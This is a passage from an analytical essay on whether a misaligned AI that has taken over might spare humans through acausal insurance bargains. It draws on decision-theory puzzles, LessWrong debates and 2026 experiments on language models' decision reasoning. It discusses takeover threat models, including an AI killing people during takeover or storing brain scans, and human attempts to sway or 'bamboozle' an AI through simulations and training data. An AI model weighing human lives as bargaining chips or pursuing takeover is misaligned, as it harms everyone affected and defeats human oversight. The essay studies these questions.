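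With coins, evidence about the success rate never raises the expected number of lost worlds where humans live, as long as the winners' spending limit stays the same. Below the threshold, that number is proportional to the success rate, so the gains from good news and the losses from bad news cancel out on average. Above the threshold, humans already live in every lost world, so good news can't raise the number, but bad news can lower it by taking the rate below the threshold.

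### Hirshleifer and early information

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer 1971) describes a similar problem in economics. In it, people trade in perfect markets but don't know which future state of the world will occur. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of identical people should pay an outsider nothing to tell everyone at the same time which state it will be.

Information can leave people worse off if it arrives before they have insured themselves, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and none in a dry one, and another farmer does the reverse. If both kinds of year are equally likely and the farmers agree to share, each gets 50 sacks every year. By the square-root measure of value, that is worth about 7.1 to each of them, compared with an average of 5 if they don't share. But if a perfect forecast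 arrives before they sign a contract, the farmer who is about to have a good harvest no longer wants to share. The forecast prevents the insurance without changing the total amount of grain. It would have done no harm if it had arrived after they signed a binding contract.

The safe planets are in the position of the lucky farmer, and so is an AI that learns that alignment is hard. The comparison does not hold when people can use the information for something other than bargaining. A farmer who gets the forecast before planting can choose a different crop, and a civilisation that learns early that alignment is hard can take more care. Raising the success rate in the hard case from one in a billion to one in a million would let the winners save everyone with 1 per cent of their resources, even if all the AIs knew the rate. That would be well worth losing some insurance.

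### What bad news takes away first

Learning that the success rate is low is more likely to rule out a large share for humans than a small one. The table shows how high the known success rate must be for the winners to obtain different things through trade in every lost world.

| What humans want in each lost world | If winners spend everything | If winners spend 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Stored minds that the AI runs later, at 10^−25 of a universe | 1 in 10^25 | 1 in 10^23 |
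| A living population, at one part in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| A hundredth of the universe | 1 per cent | 50 per cent |
| A tenth of the universe | 9 per cent | 91 per cent |

As the known success rate falls, humans lose any chance of a large share of the universe long before they lose the Earth. At rates between about one in 100 million and one in 10^25, they have too little to trade for a living population in every lost world, but still enough for stored minds, the most minimal form of survival.

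Humans would get better terms if they learned that alignment succeeds in 90 per cent of worlds. They could then get a tenth of every lost world by giving up 1.1 per cent of each won one, compared with 12 per cent at the average success rate of 45 per cent. People who want only to survive would gain very little from this, because the share they give up would fall only from 1.22 to 0.11 parts in 100 million.

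Learning the success rate before bargaining could leave people who want a substantial share everywhere much worse off. Suppose that they value each world by the square root of their share of it, that the AI has linear goals and is updateless, and that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Before they learn which it is, they can agree to take 45 per cent of every world either way. The AI neither gains nor loses on average, because AIs get 55 per cent of all resources instead of 10 per cent if alignment is easy, and 55 per cent instead of nearly everything if it is hard. Once the rate is known, humans can secure 90 per cent of every world in the easy case, but only a billionth in the hard one. By their own measure, the earlier bargain is worth 0.67 and the later ones are worth 0.47 on average.

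At the opposite extreme from bare survival, an AI would hand over nearly half its universe in return for gains in worlds that might not exist. I doubt anyone should count on this, but it is possible under the same arithmetic as the modest bargain over a single planet.

### Keeping humans until the facts are known

An AI that isn't sure whether sparing humans is worthwhile doesn't have to decide immediately. One commenter suggested that it could wait until it was able to run powerful simulations of possible trading partners, then kill humans if the trade looked bad. That way it wouldn't have to commit to giving up the Earth's sunlight forever, but it would still have to keep people alive during its early growth, when sparing them would set it back most.

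Waiting would take far fewer resources if the AI scanned people's brains and killed their bodies. It could store the scans while it investigated the success rate, then decide what to do with them. Destroying the scans is irreversible, so an AI that thinks it might find someone to trade with has a reason to keep them. If it learned that alignment succeeds in only one world in a billion, the winners could still get it to run the stored minds in exchange for about one part in 10^16 of their resources, or some four million stars each. They wouldn't have enough to compensate it for the delay that a living population would have required.

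Storage could also reduce what humans get. An AI that might have spared a living population on average terms could instead store everyone while it looked for better information. Matolcsi's scale of rewards gives much less for uploaded minds than for people left alive and free, so an AI that expected winners to use a similar scale would have some reason not to store people.

If the AI keeps people alive on Earth while it investigates, it may learn that alignment is hard only after losing the year of expansion that makes up nearly all of what it gives up by sparing them. Killing everyone at that point would save only the Earth's sunlight, about one part in 10^32 of the AI's resources. Even at a success rate of one in a billion, the winners could compensate it for that sunlight with less than one star from each of their worlds. The AI could therefore have a good reason to go on sparing humans,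 even if it wasn't updateless.

People who die during the takeover can't benefit from any of this unless the AI has scanned them first. Redwood Research lists several reasons a takeover might kill people, including that killing many of them could make the takeover more likely to succeed. An AI with that motive would kill them long before it had worked out how often alignment succeeds elsewhere.

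## Whether the parties would keep to terms set before they knew

Terms based on the average success rate save humans only if both sides keep to them after learning facts that make the terms look bad. The AI may have to keep sparing people for almost nothing in return, or the people may have to keep giving too much.

The standard puzzle about keeping to such terms comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An imaginary being called Omega, which never lies and predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have handed over $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks for the $100. The player must decide whether to pay after the coin has landed tails.

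Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that the player has seen tails, paying would only lose them $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the main theories of rational choice give different recommendations. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act physically brings about, recommends refusing. Evidential decision theory also treats an act as evidence about things it doesn't cause, but it too recommends refusing, because the player already knows how the coin fell. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory recommends paying, because that policy looked best before the toss.

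One LessWrong commenter used a symmetrical version of the problem to defend paying. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it had landed the other way. People who always pay end up with $9,900, and people who never pay end up with nothing. This doesn't settle the original case, because a player who takes paying on heads as evidence of a willingness to pay on tails can pay in this version just to get the actual $10,000.

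An AI in a lost world resembles the player who has seen tails. Sparing the humans corresponds to paying the $100, and the paperclips that winners make correspond to the $10,000. If a quantum event decided how things went, the AI is in a better position than the player, because the other branch and its paperclips are real. The AI can know which branch it is in and still want the deal, as long as it accepts that its choice bears on what the winners predicted.

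### A digit of pi

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. A paperclip maximiser finds itself in control of a universe that could hold 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Omega explains that it gave the AI control because the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, a staple maximiser would have controlled a universe that could hold 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The AI checks and confirms that the digit is odd.

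A staple maximiser then asks for the universe, arguing that both of them would have agreed to a swap before they knew the digit. At that point the swap was worth 5 × 10^19 paperclips on average, ten billion times as many as keeping control.

If a deal depends on a quantum coin, the world where the agent benefits exists elsewhere, but if it depends on a digit of pi, that world could never have existed. The difficulty of alignment is more like the digit if it is a fact of computer science. An AI that learns alignment is hard, and still spares its humans on the average terms set before it knew, is then in the same position as the paperclip maximiser handing over its universe.

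A commenter under Wei Dai's post thought at first that the AI should keep everything, because updateless reasoners need to set aside only knowledge they don't share. On this view, since both parties can compute the digit, the other world is worth nothing to either, and the staple maximiser has nothing to offer. The reply was to imagine that Omega had described the situation before the AI could compute the digit, and offered to replace the AI with one that would hand over control. Given what the AI knew then, accepting is far better. The commenter changed sides more than once and ended up confused.

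*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) concludes that someone who has to write a decision procedure now, while thinking the digit equally likely to be even or odd, should probably make it pay even when faced with a proof that it has lost. A comment under Wei Dai's post treated writing "pay" into the procedure as a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. Anyone who thinks the two equally likely should take that bet.

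The argument is persuasive for an AI that was once ignorant, but less so for one that never was, such as Wei Dai's maximiser, which can calculate the answer from the start. It is also unclear how much knowledge an agent should set aside. Wei Dai asks whether it should honour even the deals it would have made before knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. Alignment at least offers a natural place to stop, because people in the 2020s have disagreed about how hard it is, and a bargain struck from their point of view would still take basic arithmetic as known.

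In a later exchange on LessWrong, Matolcsi thought trades with logically impossible worlds were worth trying eventually, but saw a decent chance that they wouldn't work, because an AI would have trouble guessing what people in a world where 2 + 2 = 5 want. He would start with quantum branches that split off around the release of ChatGPT, let the winners in those branches reach an agreement, and then widen the coalition step by step. That seems sensible, though a world where alignment is easy is much simpler to imagine than one where 2 + 2 = 5.

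### Offers that depend on not thinking

Soares doesn't believe that good decision theory has much to do with commitments people make while ignorant. He illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for money from a cash machine in town. The driver can read people and leaves behind anyone who wouldn't pay on arrival. Soares would pay because, even at the cash machine, he would imagine that not paying meant dying in the desert, rather than because he had promised to pay.

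He expects some competent civilisations to reason the same way about their own near misses, and to use some of their resources to rescue branches where their history went wrong. The insurance pool also requires its members to decide whether to join without using what they know, or could easily find out, about their own competence.

In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt compared this to a counterfactual mugging over the 20th digit of pi, which a player could simply look up. Soares answered by treating such an offer as a payment for ignoring a fact. The player may know the fact but must not base the decision on it, and should work out, without using it, whether the payment is larger than the value of using it. A remote digit of pi is useful for almost nothing else, so the player loses very little by ignoring it, unless Omega,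 who makes the offer, picked that digit in order to cheat.

Competence is different because it is tied to the ability to reason. Soares compares the pool to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads it closely or thinks hard about it. He expects that nearly everyone who would accept it is about as doomed as we are and would bring far more lost branches than won ones. Civilisations that reason well would see that they had better uses for their insurance budget, and would rightly suspect us of trying to join a healthier pool than we belong in.

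The strength of this objection depends on what else members would use the fact for. In the earlier example of three planets, joining the pool raises each planet's chance of surviving from 50 to 87.5 per cent. A planet that would give a thousandth of its resources to go from certain death to certain survival should value that increase at about one part in 2,700 of its resources. If it thought first and learned that it was safe, it could keep its contribution, which averages less than one part in 100 million. If it had an even chance of being safe, the pool would be worth about 100,000 times what it could expect to save by thinking first.

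So a civilisation loses almost nothing by ignoring competence if this affects only its decision to join. Soares's argument depends on the better deals using up the same resources, as he guesses they would. That is possible, but the contributions are so small that a competent civilisation could often have enough for both.

Greenblatt also denied that anyone had to fool a superior civilisation. He argued that if humans have a 15 per cent chance of keeping control, they have a 15 per cent chance of being the ones who provide resources, which is a real contribution to a pool of civilisations with similar prospects. He added that they needn't settle the details now, because they only need to choose well in the worlds where they avoid a takeover.

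### Trade with agents who turn out not to exist

JamesFaville argued in a comment that traders would use the 15 per cent chance, not Soares's 2^−75. The argument starts from the premise that the trader on our side is the aligned AI that humans build if they succeed. People today can't fill that role because they can't rescue aliens or make their own decisions depend on what aliens would decide. In worlds where success was impossible, that AI never exists, so other agents would be making a deal with something that turns out to be imaginary.

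JamesFaville thinks this is normal. Someone buying insurance has a reason to avoid such partners, since the point of insurance is to be safe in whichever world turns out to be real. But an agent that wants more resources on average should accept a partner that had some chance of existing, as long as the terms make up for the risk. This gives it many more potential partners, some of whom, like humans who fear extinction, may offer very good terms.

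The comment replies that a civilisation's competence may well be linked to how its own members think, but needn't be linked to how their AI thinks. Two kinds of fact determine whether a civilisation succeeds.

1. Physical facts about its history, down to the arrangement of atoms, up to some point that could be as late as the present.
2. Logical facts about what sort of AI a civilisation with that history goes on to build.

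A trader learns little from either historical or logical facts alone. An AI could take account of everything in our history but set aside some of the logical facts, much as it might set aside a digit of pi. It would then know exactly who we were but not whether we would succeed.

How much humans have to promise to cover a year's delay depends on which estimate is used. At 15 per cent, it is 5.7 parts in 100 million of each world they win, while at 2^−75 it would be almost 400 trillion universes for each world they win.

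JamesFaville also answered the objection that better deals would crowd this one out. An AI that accepts humans' terms comes out ahead on average, and it might use its gains in further trades with others who accept imaginary partners. The deal would then compete with the alternatives no more than any profitable investment does. The deal could still fail if an updateless AI had a better offer that required everything it owned at once, or if it intrinsically disliked sparing people. Humans might also restrict the AI's use of its planets so heavily that the planets were worth little to it.

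Soares was sceptical of offers from parties that might not exist. Most people don't worry that they themselves might not exist, and he doubted that AIs would either. He also pointed out that the market becomes much more competitive once such parties can bid. JamesFaville's rule also increases competition, because an AI that listens to humans who could never have won should also listen to every other civilisation in that position.

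JamesFaville's estimate of a 30 per cent chance that insurance trade saves humanity applies only if humans have lost control of their AI and nothing requiring fewer resources has saved them. If kindness, say, kept humans alive after half of all takeovers, insurance would save them in 30 per cent of the remaining cases, or 15 per cent of all takeovers. JamesFaville separately gives a 15 per cent chance of survival through something like evidential cooperation, and 10 per cent through similar schemes that differ more substantially. Greenblatt's "wild guess" was that insurance was 35 per cent likely to matter on his own view of the risks and 20 per cent likely on Soares's, assuming that kind parties hadn't already provided most of what insurance could secure.

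### Promises to a later self

The people who would have to give up resources are those who have already survived. Matolcsi feared that a million years after a good outcome, with his friends all safe, trading ten planets for one might look like a waste to him. He therefore wanted to commit now, which he described as his current self yelling at his future self to bail people out anyway.

Wei Dai didn't see what force this could have, since nothing we do today binds people after such a transformation. If a child vowed to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, the adult would ignore it. Another commenter, Ben Pace, had known adults to keep such promises to themselves, though he agreed this was unusual. Matolcsi thought the comparison supported his view if the amounts matched. A child who vowed to spend a hundred-millionth of a fortune on action figures would probably get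 them, since an adult with a billion dollars would have to spend only $10.

Wei Dai still asked why the adult would bother. People might do it because they weren't sure whether they owed something to their former selves, but Wei Dai expected future people to reject that idea.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised against committing to the scheme, because acausal trade might turn out to be dangerous, and suggested committing only to think carefully about it afterwards. Matolcsi worried that a later self with nothing at stake would think carefully and decide to be a total utilitarian. He eventually agreed that nobody should make very direct commitments until people know how to deal with blackmail, and instead promised to remember how scary things had been.

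Only a few people need to keep such a promise. If everyone now alive owned an equal share of the universe, about 450 of them could supply everything needed at a 15 per cent success rate, or 45,000 could each give 1 per cent. The danger is that nobody will still want to, or that everyone else won't let them. Matolcsi took Soares's comments to suggest that people might all come to share the same values after enough reflection, and replied in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that a future without even a tiny dissenting faction didn't sound very glorious. Relying on a small faction seems the better bet for humans' side of the bargain, because it is much easier to believe that one person in 100,000 would be sentimental about the 2020s than that humanity as a whole would be.

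DiGiovanni objected, more basically, that he cares only about the real world. He knew of no reason to act as if unreal worlds mattered except a rule that people should be consistent over time, and he saw no independent support for that rule. Wei Dai found this position puzzling, because a person who holds it will sometimes want to restrict the choices of a later self who knows strictly more about which world is real. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives. In the desert, the hitchhiker gains if the driver predicts that he will pay, but once he reaches the cash machine, he gains by keeping the money.

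The objection doesn't rule out giving up resources for people in other quantum branches, who are as real as anyone, but it does rule out most of what the average terms require in the earlier example of easy and hard alignment. If alignment is easy, an eleventh of that amount would save everyone who is actually in danger, and the rest would be for the sake of people in a world that could never have existed.

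Wei Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory but still thinks it is better than any other specific proposal. Wei Dai would follow something like it in the future only if it still seemed right, not because of a commitment. Wei Dai was even less keen on building it into AIs. If an agent using the theory would always endorse it, an AI that starts out with the theory would never give it up, even if the theory is mistaken.

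### What the AI's decision theory allows

Humans' promises are useless if the AI's way of reasoning doesn't let it respond to them. If an AI has linear goals and trusts the winners to keep their promises, the main decision theories disagree about whether it should respond.

| How the AI decides | Humans won in other real branches | Humans could never have won | The AI thinks humans may be simulating it |
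|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts, if the expected reward is large enough |
| Evidential decision theory, using all it knows | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts, if the expected reward is large enough |
| Updateless decision theory | Accepts | Accepts only if it also sets aside logical facts | Accepts, if the total payment is large enough |

Matolcsi designed the simulations partly for AIs in the top row, since he considered causal decision theory very common among humans and thought the first AI to take over might follow something like it. Habryka disagreed that it was common among humans, citing how they naturally respond to threats. He also warned that older superintelligences might retaliate against anyone who fooled a young one. Matolcsi answered that he wasn't threatening or fooling anybody, since the AIs would really get their planets.

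One of Matolcsi's critics on LessWrong argues that a causal reasoner might even be easier for humans to deal with. Distant updateless agents gain nothing by promising rewards to an AI that never thinks about them. Humans can put their offer in writing where the AI will read it, so they would face no competition at first. They might then persuade the AI to become an updateless agent that trades on their behalf. The plan works only while the AI considers no other possible simulators.

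The commenter Lao Mein thought that any AI open to such arguments would be exploited by the first person who tried, and so would never take over. Another commenter, Ape in the coat, compared the deal to a bet with someone who has already looked at the coin. Greenblatt answered that the AI gets more resources on average, which distinguishes a trade from a mugging. That is right if the winners hand over what they promised and the AI's estimate of how often they win is roughly correct. An AI that can't check either condition has some reason to be wary.

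The AI may also not be very reflective. Matolcsi took seriously the possibility that an AI would decide that simulations and acausal trade weren't real, and kill everyone. JamesFaville expected AIs from Earth to be interested in trading, but wasn't sure how strongly they would tend towards updateless reasoning.

### Deciding while young

Greenblatt explained how a young AI's weak predictions can prevent a trade. If the AI is only guessing whether the winners will keep their side of the trade, it will do the same thing whether or not they do. The winners know this, so they have no reason to keep their side. The AI can work that out too, so it has no reason to spare anyone.

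The AI's conduct need only depend slightly on the winners' conduct, though. Suppose the winners would give up a thousandth of their resources to go from no survivors in lost worlds to humans surviving in all of them. If the deal requires them to give up 5.7 parts in 100 million, they gain as long as doing so raises the probability of survival by at least one in 18,000. An AI that guesses only slightly better than chance could meet that standard.

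The AI also gains nothing by sparing people if the winners would make the same number of paperclips anyway. If sparing humans raised the chance that the winners make the promised paperclips by only 1 percentage point, they would have to offer 100 times as much, or 5.7 parts in a million, which would still be within their means.

Greenblatt suggested that a well-specified binding commitment from humanity might also be enough, although people in other branches, or aliens, would have to make similar commitments. Matolcsi wrote his post mainly to give a young AI evidence that some people intended to keep their side of the bargain. A commenter expected an AI to ignore such a message in its training data because the data contains so much other nonsense.

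An AI's youth helps the bargain in one way. If the AI hasn't yet worked out whether alignment is hard, it can accept average terms for the ordinary reason that they look good given everything it knows. It doesn't have to set aside any logical facts until it learns them. If by then it has changed its own code so that it will never harm humans, as Matolcsi's scheme requires, it can't go back on the deal even if it regrets it.

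### How language models reason about such choices

Experiments give some idea of whether existing AI systems treat their own choices as evidence about others' choices. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, collecting ten answers for each setting. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed the other player essentially every time.

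Six of the models never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100 per cent, and its usual reason was that it had no control over a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven answers out of ten at 80 per cent similarity, but in none at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every level.

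The models that cooperated mostly explained cooperation as the best way to achieve their goals, which is also why a paperclip maximiser would trade. The share of explanations that included reasoning like Hofstadter's rose with the similarity score, reaching up to 96 per cent. But a misaligned AI and the humans who beat its counterpart elsewhere might not be very similar. Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise, which doesn't suggest that they were carefully judging how closely two decisions were linked.

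More capable models seem to favour evidential reasoning. Much of the evidence comes from DTBench, a benchmark of 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 test which decision theory a model's answers favour. In 2026, Anthropic reported in its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models tended to have more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

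That tendency would help with trade between real branches, but an AI needs to be updateless to keep its side of the deal after it learns that no winners exist. DTBench provides little evidence of whether an AI is updateless. Emery Cooper reviewed 17 attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. Ordinary evidential reasoning and its updateless version recommend the same thing on 13 of them and differ on only two.

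When asked which decision theory they prefer, models tend to choose ones that LessWrong writers developed. In one 2026 experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, in all 100 trials. They may have learned this preference from LessWrong or from text influenced by it, and a stated preference doesn't show what a model would do with a universe at stake.

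Training can also push a model toward causal answers. The same experimenters used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, in situations resembling a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Afterward, 24 of its answers to the DTBench attitude questions had moved from evidential to causal, and only two had moved the other way.
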